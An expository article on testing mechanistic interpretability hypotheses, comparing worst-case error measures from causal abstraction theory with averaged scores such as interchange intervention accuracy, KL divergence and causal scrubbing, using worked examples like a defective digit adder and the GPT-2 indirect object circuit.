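# Worst-Case Search and Expected-Error Scores for Testing Interpretability Hypotheses

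## Testing a proposed algorithm against a neural network

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out. A network is a long chain of arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Anyone with the file can read every number, but reading them does not give a usable explanation of why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore propose a simpler procedure with a few meaningful steps, and a map from those steps to the parts of the network that perform them. The procedure and the map make up an interpretability hypothesis.

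To test a hypothesis, researchers change the network's internal state partway through a computation and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. A single test provides little evidence, so they run many and combine the results. They can average the disagreement between the predicted and actual outputs over a random sample of tests, which gives an expected-error score, or look for the largest disagreement in a stated set of tests, which is called worst-case search. A hypothesis can score very well on average and still fail the worst-case search.

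Comparing a network's ordinary answers with an algorithm's cannot show which algorithm the network uses, though it would be easier. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps. Even without useless steps, a network that adds three numbers could start with either the first two or the last two and give the same answers.

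### Network and algorithm as causal models

The theory behind these tests treats both the network and the algorithm as deterministic causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines such a model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of the others. In a network, the variables are the inputs, the outputs and the activations (the numbers that the internal units produce), and the trained weights determine the mechanisms. In an algorithm, a variable might be "the sum of the first two digits".

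An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value, replacing the variable's mechanism with a constant, and lets the rest of the computation run. Anyone with a copy of a network can set any activation exactly, while economists and brain scientists can rarely intervene so cleanly on the systems they study. Geiger and colleagues conclude from this that claims about a network's structure should meet a high standard of falsification.

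The map assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network components and a function that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. Under the hypothesis, the remaining, unmapped components are irrelevant. A hypothesis can therefore be wrong because its algorithm is wrong or because it maps a correct algorithm to the wrong components. Theorists use the term τ-abstraction only when the algorithm and the network agree exactly in every context and under every allowed intervention. Here τ is the map between the states of the two models.

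### Interchange interventions

If an experimenter sets a neuron to an arbitrary number, nobody knows what that number represents. Experimenters therefore usually use a value that the network itself produces on another input, a method called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an imaginary network that adds three numbers and is hypothesized to store the sum of the first two at one location. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and records the activations at that location. The experimenter then runs the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), overwrites the same location with the recorded activations, and lets the network finish. Making the same swap in the algorithm changes its intermediate sum to 4 + 5 = 9, and the third number is still 3, so it outputs 12. If the network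 also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

The location plays the role of the sum only if the agreement holds for every pair of base and source. In a small system, researchers can check every pair. Geiger and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, built a network by hand to decide whether two pairs of shapes match in the same way (both pairs equal, or both unequal). With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 swaps for each of the two intermediate variables and 531,441 swaps that overwrite both at once from two different sources. They ran code that checked all of these swaps and found agreement on every one. A language model accepts vastly more inputs, so researchers test only a sample of pairs.

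Swapping activations tests whether a location influences the network's output. A probe, which is a second, small model trained to read the sum off the activations, can succeed even at a location with no influence, because the network may carry information that it never uses. A swap at such a location would change nothing. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* makes the converse point that if no swap at a location ever alters the output, that location plays no causal role in the behaviour.

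Trained networks seldom represent a quantity in a single neuron, so researchers more often run the same test by swapping activations along a set of directions in activation space. They commonly find these directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a rotation of the space until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

### Circuits and resample ablation

A more modest hypothesis is that a subset of a network's components, called a circuit, produces a behaviour by itself, without specifying what each component computes. Geiger and colleagues fit circuits into the same theory by writing down a very small algorithm with an input, an output, and a switch that represents whether the connections outside the circuit are intact. The hypothesis is that flipping the switch preserves the behaviour.

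To reverse the test, the experimenter has to disable everything outside the circuit. Setting those components to zero is crude, since later parts of the network may rely on their usual average output. Resample ablation replaces each outside component's output with its output on a different input, often called the corrupted input. This is an interchange intervention on the parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies it to individual connections. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. To cut the connection from X to Y, the method subtracts X's normal contribution from Y's input and adds the contribution X makes on the corrupted input. X can therefore send its normal output to one component and a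 corrupted output to another.

The experimenter then needs a measure of how far the circuit's output has drifted from the full network's. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With M(t) for the probability that the full model gives to token t, and C(t) for the circuit's, it is

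$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\log\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the model's and circuit's distributions are the same, and it grows fastest where the circuit gives a low probability to an output that the model gives a high probability. If the model gives 90% to "Mary" and 10% to "John", a circuit that gives each name 50% has a divergence of about 0.37 (using natural logarithms), and a circuit that reverses the model's probabilities has a divergence of about 1.76.

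### The indirect object identification task

Those two names come from a widely studied test case. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). An algorithm can do it in three steps: find the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

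GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads detect the repeated name, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) steer later heads away from it, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. The other classes support this process or work against the answer, and one of them consists of backup heads. When the researchers knocked out all the Name Mover Heads, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

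Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the full model ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. (Such figures depend on the prompts and the scoring; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same task and model.) The average gap between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, was 3.56. Knocking out the heads outside the circuit reduced the gap by 0.46, so the circuit retains 87% of the performance. To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar and removes the clue of the repeated name. This differs from resample ablation. They also left the network's other main components, the multilayer perceptrons, running, so the claim concerns attention heads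 only. Because the 87% compares two averages, it doesn't show how well the circuit does on any particular sentence.

### A constructed example: the digit adder

A hypothetical network, simple enough to check by hand, shows how much an average error can leave undetermined. The network takes three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, stores S at one site, and then adds c.

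Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 1, 2). The site holds 3 when the network runs on the base and 5 when it runs on the source. If we set the site to 5 during the run on the base, the network outputs 5 + 3 = 8. The algorithm also predicts 8, so the swap succeeds.

We now add a hidden defect to the network. When a and b are both 9, the site stores 17 instead of 18. A separate path, which bypasses the site and is not mapped in the hypothesis, adds 1 to the output whenever the input being processed has a = b = 9. On (9, 9, 4), the network computes 17 + 4 + 1 = 22, which is correct. The network is correct on all 1,000 possible inputs, so ordinary testing would not reveal the defect.

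A swap can produce one error without the other, so that they no longer cancel. With source (9, 9, 4) and base (1, 2, 3), the site receives 17 and the bypass adds nothing, so the network outputs 20 where the algorithm predicts 21. With the roles reversed, the site receives 3 but the bypass still adds 1, so the network outputs 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 where the algorithm predicts 7. If base and source both begin with two nines, the errors cancel again. In the table, S is the source's true sum and c is the base's third digit.

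| Base has a = b = 9 | Source has a = b = 9 | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction | Share of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | S + c | S + c | 98.01% |
| no | yes | 17 + c | 18 + c | 0.99% |
| yes | no | S + c + 1 | S + c | 0.99% |
| yes | yes | 17 + c + 1 | 18 + c | 0.01% |

The shares assume that every digit is equally likely and that base and source are independent. One input in a hundred has a = b = 9, and a swap fails when exactly one of the two inputs has these values. This happens 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of the time, or for 19,800 of the million possible pairs. The usual summary score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of sampled interchange interventions on which the network and the hypothesis give the same output. Its expected value here is 98.02%.

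The hypothesis is false, even though most people would take 98.02% as strong support for it. The site holds 17 for (8, 9) and (9, 8), where the sum is 17, but also for (9, 9), where it is 18. Geiger and colleagues describe the general case: when one internal value stands for two different values of the algorithm's variable, no translation between them exists and the abstraction does not hold. The error is in mapping S to the site alone. The site and bypass together carry S, and swapping both at once would give the predicted output every time. The failures are also unevenly spread, with 99% of swaps failing for a base that begins with two nines.

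This network never gives a wrong answer, so every failed swap counts against the hypothesis. Trained networks do make mistakes, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) first discards the inputs that the network gets wrong, to avoid mistaking the network's errors for flaws in the interpretation.

A trained network can also answer perfectly while some swaps fail. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly, then used DAS to look for partial sums at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4 they could find each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the complete sum. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the network had already added the first two numbers did better than the hypotheses for the other pairs, but it was only partly accurate. The only hypothesis with a perfect score at every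 layer had the complete sum as its one internal variable. They call it trivial because it makes no claim about the steps that lead to the sum. They ask whether an explanation is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could be completely misleading.

We can ask how often the hypothesis fails when bases and sources come from a stated distribution, and whether it fails anywhere in the stated set of inputs and interventions. For the digit adder, the hypothesis fails 1.98% of the time, so the answer to the second question is yes. If the distribution changes so that half of all bases and half of all sources begin with two nines, the failure rate rises to 50%, but the answer to the second question is still yes.

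## Worst-case error and τ-abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018) defined τ-abstraction in *Abstracting Causal Models*, requiring a hypothesis to hold without exception. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) allowed for error, measured it by its largest value, and then replaced parts of that maximum with averages. Both papers concern causal models in general and take their examples from elections, gases and the climate, but the definitions apply unchanged to a network and an algorithm.

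### Two routes to a high-level state

The network is the low-level model, L, and the algorithm is the high-level model, H. Each has a context, which is the values it receives from outside (for a network, its input). Each also reaches a state, which is the values of all its other variables. The state map τ translates every state of L into a state of H, and the context map τ_U translates the contexts.

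Suppose an experimenter makes the intervention i while L runs in context u. Two routes lead from there to a state of H. The experimenter can let L finish and translate the state it reaches, or can translate u and i first and run H on the translations. H is a τ-abstraction of L when both routes always end in the same state:

$$\tau\big(L(u,i)\big)=H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega_\tau(i)\big)\quad\text{for every context } u \text{ and every allowed intervention } i.$$

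Here L(u, i) is the state that L reaches in context u under intervention i, and ω_τ is the map that translates interventions. So that H contains nothing that L lacks, every state and context of H must also be the translation of one in L, and H's allowed interventions must be exactly the translations of L's.

The equation compares whole states, so both the intermediate variables and the outputs must agree. The digit adder fails this condition even without an intervention. On the input (9, 9, 4), the outputs agree, but the site holds 17 where S is 18. A score that compares only outputs can miss this kind of mismatch, which is why Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, warn that even a perfect IIA does not certify an abstraction.

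### How the state map determines the interventions

Beckers and Halpern derive ω_τ from τ, so the researcher cannot choose it freely. A low-level intervention sets some variables of L to particular values, and τ maps each state of L with those values to a state of H. If the resulting states are exactly the states of H in which certain variables have certain values, ω_τ translates the intervention as setting those variables to those values. Otherwise ω_τ is undefined for the intervention, and it cannot be an allowed intervention.

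In the original hypothesis about the digit adder, τ gets S from the site and ignores the bypass. Setting the site to 5 leaves exactly the states of the algorithm in which S is 5, so it counts as setting S to 5. Setting the bypass to 1 rules out no states of the algorithm, so ω_τ translates it as the empty intervention, which sets nothing. The abstraction can then hold only if setting the bypass changes nothing that τ uses, but on the input (1, 2, 3) it changes the output from 6 to 7. Interventions on unmapped components therefore also test a hypothesis, provided the allowed set includes them. According to Méloux and colleagues, existing error measures mostly take the researcher's choice of relevant components as given and leave the rest untested.

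In the corrected hypothesis, τ adds the site and the bypass to get S. Setting the site to 5 and the bypass to 0 counts as setting S to 5, and so does setting them to 4 and 1. Setting only the site to 5 leaves S at 5 or 6, depending on the bypass, and no intervention on the algorithm corresponds to that. So the corrected hypothesis, which is an exact τ-abstraction, does not allow the single-site swaps that refuted the first hypothesis.

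A researcher sometimes has to exclude interventions that ω_τ can translate. Beckers and Halpern describe an object whose speed, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass is compatible with any pair of energies, because speed and height can vary, so ω_τ translates it as the empty intervention. But doubling an object's mass while its speed and height stay the same doubles both energies, whereas the empty intervention changes neither. The energy model is still a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions set either all three quantities or none. Anyone who claims that a model is a τ-abstraction therefore has to list the allowed interventions, because the claim can be true for one list and false for another.

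### Looser and stricter definitions

In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a definition called exact transformation for models that come with a probability distribution over contexts. It let the researcher choose the map between interventions, and Beckers and Halpern tightened it because small examples showed that it was too permissive. Two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if each allows only the empty intervention and puts all its probability on a single context. A model in which X₁ causes X₂ and a model in which the two are independent also count as transformations of each other if the researcher pairs "set X₁" in the first with "set X₁ and X₂ to the same value" in the second. A high-level model can even contain an extra switch that is always on in practice, with arbitrary equations for when it is off. τ-abstraction avoids all three problems because it involves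 no distribution that one could tune, τ fixes the translation of interventions, and every high-level state needs a low-level counterpart.

Strong abstraction also fixes which interventions are allowed. Every intervention on H must be the translation of some intervention on L, and the two routes must agree for every low-level intervention that ω_τ can translate. The energy model fails this test because of interventions that set only the mass.

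Constructive abstraction also requires τ to work group by group, as the map in an interpretability hypothesis usually does, with one more, possibly empty, group for unmapped components. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give an example with data on restaurant meals and body mass. A food scientist merges carbohydrates (C), fat (F) and protein (P) into one variable, calories, with the formula 4C + 9F + 4P, and drops the restaurant's name. This merger is sound only if meals with equal calories affect body mass equally. Merging the two components of cholesterol into total cholesterol fails the corresponding condition because they have opposite effects on heart disease.

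Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from some technical conditions. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, still see no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They add a stricter notion that requires the two models' individual mechanisms to correspond, not only the results of interventions.

### The largest disagreement: d_max and d_τ

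High-level models in science rarely satisfy any of these definitions exactly. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly inaccurate for every real gas but still extremely useful. Beckers and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the two routes end, using a distance d between states that the researcher chooses. This distance might be the square root of a weighted sum of squared differences, with larger weights for the variables that matter more. Two researchers with different weights can rank the same hypotheses differently, and the theory does not specify which weights to use.

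The simplest case involves two models that have the same variables and allowed interventions and differ only in their equations, such as a network before and after a small change to its weights. Their distance is the largest gap between their states over all allowed interventions and all contexts:

$$d_{\max}(M_1,M_2)=\max_{i,\,u}\; d\big(M_1(u,i),\,M_2(u,i)\big).$$

If this distance is at most α, every prediction of one model lies within α of the other's. Beckers and colleagues include interventions on several variables at once in the maximum, because some differences between models appear only when one sets two variables together.

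For a network and an algorithm, whose states are different kinds of object, the comparison has to take place after translation. Write e(u, i) for the gap between the ends of the two routes:

$$e(u,i)=d\Big(\tau\big(L(u,i)\big),\;H\big(\tau_U(u),\omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big),\qquad d_\tau(L,H)=\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{i,\,u}\; e(u,i).$$

H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L if d_τ is at most α. With α = 0 this is τ-abstraction again.

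For the digit adder, let d be the largest difference in any variable of the algorithm. If we compare each input with itself, the worst-case error is 1 for the original hypothesis and 0 for the corrected one. The error of 1 does not depend on how often a and b are both 9.

The minimum over context maps makes d_τ more lenient than it looks. Under every intervention on the site, the network with input (9, 9, 4) behaves exactly like the algorithm with input (8, 9, 5). In both cases, S starts at 17 and the output is the site's value plus 5. A context map that pairs these two inputs hides the defect on that input. No context map can hide it on every input, because some network input must be paired with the algorithm's (9, 9, 4), where S is 18, and the site never reaches 18 without an intervention. Beckers and colleagues take the best context map because they consider its role minor. In interpretability,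 however, the contexts are inputs that both models receive, and few researchers would accept an explanation in which the network treats a 4 as a 5, so it makes sense to fix the context map in advance.

### From maxima to averages

Once contexts have probabilities, one can average over them. Beckers and colleagues do this first and keep the maximum over interventions:

$$\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{i}\;\sum_{u}P(u)\,e(u,i).$$

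The context map must now send the network's distribution over contexts to the algorithm's distribution. A small value means no allowed intervention produces a large error on average, though some may still produce large errors on particular inputs.

The second average concerns the many ways to carry out one high-level intervention. A thermostat set to 70°F could in principle superheat one corner of a room and freeze the rest so that the mean comes out right. Beckers and colleagues point out that nobody has this in mind when they set a thermostat, and that an abstraction often exists precisely to exclude such boundary cases. (Whether extreme interventions are fair tests of a neural network is disputed.) A heater with a fan makes fairly even temperatures far more likely, and an intervention distribution records knowledge of this kind. It gives the probability P(i | j) that the low-level intervention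 i is how the high-level intervention j comes about. The distance becomes

$$\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{j}\;\sum_{u}P(u)\sum_{i}P(i\mid j)\,e(u,i),$$

and the only remaining maximum, apart from the choice of context map, runs over high-level interventions.

An average treats one error of 1 like ten errors of 0.1. Someone who cares about serious errors and not about small ones can instead ask how probable an error of at least β is. For two models with the same variables, this gives

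$$d_\beta(M_1,M_2)=\max_{i}\;P\Big(\big\{u:\ d\big(M_1(u,i),M_2(u,i)\big)\ge\beta\big\}\Big).$$

If d_β is at most α, under every allowed intervention the models differ by β or more with probability at most α. The version for a network and an algorithm replaces the distance inside the braces with e(u, i), and one can add an intervention distribution as before.

### One table of errors, four scores

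A small invented example shows how the scores differ. The algorithm has two interventions, A and B. The network can realise A as a1 or a2, two activation patterns that τ translates to the same value, and it can realise B as b1 or b2. The contexts u1 and u2 have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the context map is fixed.

| Low-level intervention | Realises | Probability given A or B | Error in u1 | Error in u2 | Average over contexts |
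|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | A | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| b1 | B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b2 | B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

The full maximum is 1, from a2 in context u2. Averaging over contexts reduces the error of a2 to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is still the highest value in the last column. Also averaging over realisations gives A an error of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and B an error of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.12. If A and B are equally likely, the overall average is 0.07.

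| Contexts | Realisations | High-level interventions | Score | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | maximum | maximum | 1 | a2 in u2 |
| average | maximum | maximum | 0.2 | a2 |
| average | average | maximum | 0.12 | B |
| average | average | average | 0.07 | A and B together |

Replacing a maximum with an average can never raise the score, so the numbers fall from row to row. The worst intervention also changes. A researcher using either of the first two rules will investigate A, and in particular what the network does with the pattern a2. A researcher using the third rule will investigate B, whose error under that rule is six times A's, and may never look at a2.

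The tail probability depends on the threshold in much the same way. With β = 0.5, only a2 in context u2 counts as an error, so a2 is the worst low-level intervention, and it is in error with probability 0.2. With β = 0.1, b1 and b2 are always in error, while a2 is still in error only 20% of the time. Drawing the high-level intervention, its realisation and the context at random gives an error of 0.5 or more with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. With β = 0.5, the models therefore agree 99% of the time, but the remaining 1% contains the largest error in the table.

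These scores also depend on the probabilities of a1 and a2, which someone has to choose. If a2 had a probability above 0.6, A would have the larger error under the third rule too. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) object in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that practitioners are unlikely to agree on such weights when there are many low-level variables. They add that every individual realisation may fail to produce the intended high-level result even when the average matches it.

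The choice can change the causal claim itself. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, the owners of two shops that sell the same two products want to know how total sales affect revenue. Suppose the prices are 10 and 20, and sales of the two products vary independently and by equal amounts. One owner reaches each sales target with the mix of products that customers usually buy at that total, so each extra sale adds 15 to revenue on average. The other leaves sales of the cheaper product unchanged and reaches the target by advertising the expensive one, so each extra sale adds 20. Both owners are right, because the effect of raising total sales by one depends on which product's sales increase.

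Zhu and colleagues conclude that the definition of a high-level intervention should include a distribution over low-level states. By default, they suggest the distribution those states have in ordinary operation when the high-level variable takes the chosen value. Interchange interventions with randomly drawn source inputs follow this default, and therefore weight a pattern like a2 by how often it occurs among the source inputs.

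### Combining an approximation with an exact abstraction

Researchers often explain a network in stages. They may find an algorithm that matches it exactly and then simplify the algorithm, or they may simplify the network first and find an algorithm for the simpler network. Beckers and colleagues prove a bound for each order.

If H is an exact τ-abstraction of L, and a simpler algorithm H′ stays within α of H as measured by d_max, then H′ is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L. The translated state of L equals the state of H, so the error of H′ relative to L is the same as its error relative to H, which is at most α.

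Now let L′ be the real network and L a simplified version within α of it, and let H be an exact τ-abstraction of L. The error of H as a description of L′ is at most kα, where

$$k=\max_{i,\,u}\;\frac{d_H\big(\tau(L'(u,i)),\,\tau(L(u,i))\big)}{d_L\big(L'(u,i),\,L(u,i)\big)}.$$

The factor k is the largest factor by which τ multiplies a difference between the two networks. It is needed because α measures a distance between network states (d_L), while the final error is a distance between algorithm states (d_H), and the two distances may be only weakly related. Suppose τ translates an activation above 0.5 as "yes" and any other as "no", and these two values are 1 apart. If the real activation is 0.501 and the simplified one is 0.499, τ turns a difference of 0.002 into a difference of 1, so k is at least 500. Any hypothesis that sorts continuous activations into categories has boundaries like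 this one.

The formula for k is also awkward to use directly. Evaluating it requires running both networks under every allowed intervention and translating the results, which is already enough to compute the high-level error without k. The bound is helpful when k can be bounded some other way, for instance when τ is a linear function of the activations and one can calculate the most it stretches any vector.

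Conversely, Beckers and colleagues show that an approximate abstraction cannot always be split into an exact abstraction and an approximation, which would let each source of error be studied separately. Their first counterexample has a low-level model with three variables, A, B and C, that all copy the same input, which is always 0. The high-level model records whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C, and both answers are always no. Setting B to 1 makes both answers yes at the low level, so the abstraction is only approximate. Making it exact by changing the low-level model would require A to follow B whenever someone sets B, and B to follow A whenever someone sets A. A and B would then cause each other, and the theory excludes causal loops.

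The second counterexample shows that changing the algorithm's equations cannot always repair a hypothesis. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, and a hypothesis groups X₁ and X₃ into one high-level variable, Y₁, and makes X₂ the other, Y₂. Changing X₁ changes X₂, and changing X₂ changes X₃, so Y₁ and Y₂ would each have to cause the other. Because of this grouping, no equations for Y₁ and Y₂ can make the abstraction exact without a loop. An interpretability hypothesis has this problem if it assigns an early and a late layer to one variable and a layer between them to another.

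The grouping in the chain example is constructive, so a constructive map does not guarantee that any algorithm exactly abstracts the network. However, Beckers and colleagues prove that for any constructive approximate abstraction, H is an exact abstraction of some modified low-level model, which can be found in time polynomial in the number of allowed interventions times the number of contexts. Every constructive hypothesis about a network is therefore exactly true of some other model with the same variables. The theorem does not limit how far that model is from the real network, so its existence alone is not evidence for the hypothesis. A language model also has too many contexts for the construction to be feasible.

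### Supremum and expectation in later measures

Later authors still compare two routes but disagree about how to combine the errors. Méloux and colleagues write the shared part as an error E(ν, μ), where ν is a high-level intervention and μ is one of its low-level realisations. This leaves open how to measure dissimilarity and how to aggregate over ν and μ.

Zennaro and colleagues take the worst case, in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023), and again in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024). (A supremum is a maximum that also makes sense for infinite sets.) Their error is

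$$\max_{(i,\,Y)\in J}\; D_{JS}\big(\text{translated distribution of } Y \text{ in } L \text{ under } i,\ \ \text{distribution of } Y' \text{ in } H \text{ under } \omega(i)\big),$$

where J lists pairs of an intervention i and a set of outcome variables Y, Y′ is the high-level counterpart of Y, and ω translates the intervention. D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute it for distributions p and q, one forms their midpoint m = (p + q)/2, averages the KL divergences of p and of q from m, and takes the square root. Unlike the KL divergence, it is symmetric, and it stays finite when one distribution gives zero probability to something that the other considers possible.

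This maximum runs over interventions but not over contexts, because each distribution already pools all the contexts. Consider a network that answers "yes" on half of its inputs, and an algorithm that always gives the opposite answer. Both produce "yes" with probability one half, so with no intervention their Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 even though they disagree on every input. Detecting the disagreement would require either interventions in J that fix the input or an input-by-input comparison, as in d_τ and the error measure of Méloux and colleagues. The maximum also covers only the pairs in J. The full list of pairs is very large and includes many pointless ones, such as the effect of a result on its own cause, so Zennaro and colleagues select the pairs by hand in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*.

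The maximum error over that list supports a guarantee for each member. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) restates one such result for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. For every action, the average rewards in the detailed and abstract models differ by at most the worst-case error plus a second term for errors about the rewards themselves. The agent can use the abstract model to rule out an action only because the bound holds for that particular action.

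For errors of this kind, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) prove in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* that the error of two abstractions in sequence is at most the sum of their separate errors. The bound has no factor like k because applying the same translation to two distributions cannot increase the Jensen–Shannon distance between them, whereas it can increase a distance between individual states.

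In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023), Kekić and colleagues replace the maximum over interventions with an expectation, which they say is to focus on average performance. They see the choice of intervention distribution as an advantage because a researcher can give more weight to the interventions that matter in the domain. Méloux and colleagues classify both this measure and the work of Zhu and colleagues as using expectations, with the KL divergence as the measure of dissimilarity, and note that an expectation is easy to estimate from samples. Zhu and colleagues mainly average the effect of a high-level intervention over its realisations.

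The expected loss in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* is zero exactly when the two models agree for all interventions except a set with probability zero. If there are finitely many interventions and each has positive probability, a zero average therefore implies a zero maximum. A positive average limits the maximum much less tightly. A test with probability p contributes p times its error to the average, so its error can be as large as the average divided by p. In the table of errors above, the average is 0.07 and the test of a2 in u2 has probability 0.01, so the average alone would allow an error of 7 on that test.

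In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) average the error over interventions and take the worst distribution of contexts, whereas Beckers and colleagues average over contexts and take the worst intervention. Felekis and colleagues want an abstraction that still holds when the data change. They consider it infeasible to learn one that agrees under every possible distribution, because that would take data from infinitely many environments, so they require a small error only for distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one.

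In the table, the same idea could let the probability of u2 rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The average error over all interventions is 0.05 in u1 and 0.15 in u2, so the expected error under the worst permitted distribution is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. This is higher than the original 0.07 but still far below 1, because a2 is a rare way to realise A under every distribution of contexts.

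## Expected-error scores and the failures they hide

Interpretability researchers rarely compute the maxima of the previous section. They draw inputs and interventions at random, measure the disagreement on each draw, and report an average. Such a score has the form

$$\text{expected error}=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim P,\;i\sim Q}\big[e(u,i)\big],$$

where P is the distribution of inputs, Q is the intervention distribution, and e(u, i) is the disagreement on one test. Some widely used scores depart from this form. They average the network's results and the hypothesis's results separately and then compare the two averages, which can hide errors that an average of disagreements would reveal.

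### Averages of disagreements and differences of averages

For IIA, write N(b, s) for the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, and A(b, s) for the algorithm's output after the same swap. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA}=1-\mathbb{E}_{b,s}\big[\mathbf{1}\{N(b,s)\neq A(b,s)\}\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they agree. Researchers usually draw b and s independently from one dataset, so the choice of dataset settles both P and Q. Being wrong by 1 costs as much as being wrong by 10.

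Tests of circuits commonly average the KL divergence instead. With x as the input and x′ as the corrupted input that supplies the ablated components, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,x')\big)\big].$$

This average increases when the circuit's probabilities change, even if the most probable answer stays the same. IIA usually compares only the most probable answers, so the two scores can rank hypotheses differently. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) simplified a small handwritten-digit classifier by keeping only 64 of the 512 units in one layer. One version replaced each removed unit with a constant, and another replaced it with a weighted sum of retained units. Under random swaps, the weighted sums matched the original network's top answer more often than the constants did, raising IIA by about 5 percentage points, but they matched its probabilities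 less well, raising the average KL divergence by about 1.18.

Wang and colleagues' score for the IOI circuit is a difference of averages. Let F_M(x) be the gap between the two names' logits in the full model on sentence x, and F_C(x) the gap in the circuit. Their figure of 0.46 is the left-hand side of

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[F_M(x)]-\mathbb{E}[F_C(x)]\,\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|F_M(x)-F_C(x)\big|.$$

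The right-hand side is the average change per sentence, which can be much larger. If a circuit's gap is 3 too high on half the sentences and 3 too low on the other half, the difference of averages is 0 but the average change is 3. The two sides are equal only if all the circuit's errors are in the same direction.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a procedure called causal scrubbing that also compares averages. If a hypothesis is true, many swaps should make no difference to the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps at once and measures the change in the network's loss, a number that expresses how wrong its answers are. The procedure has five steps:

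1. Draw a reference input and note its correct answer.
2. Starting from the output, consider each part of the network that feeds into it. If the hypothesis maps the part to a variable, draw another input on which this variable has the same value as on the reference input. For example, if the part supposedly records only whether a number is at least 3, an input with a 7 can stand in for one with a 5.
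3. If the part is unmapped, draw any input at random and use the part's activations on that input.
4. Treat the parts that feed into each mapped part in the same way, and continue back to the network's inputs. The final computation combines activations from many different inputs.
5. Compute the loss of the output against the reference input's correct answer. Repeat for many reference inputs and average.

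The average is the scrubbed loss. Researchers often convert it into a percentage with the help of a baseline, the loss that results from shuffling the correct answers at random:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

At 100%, the scrubbed network performs as well on average as the original one. At 0%, it does no better than the baseline.

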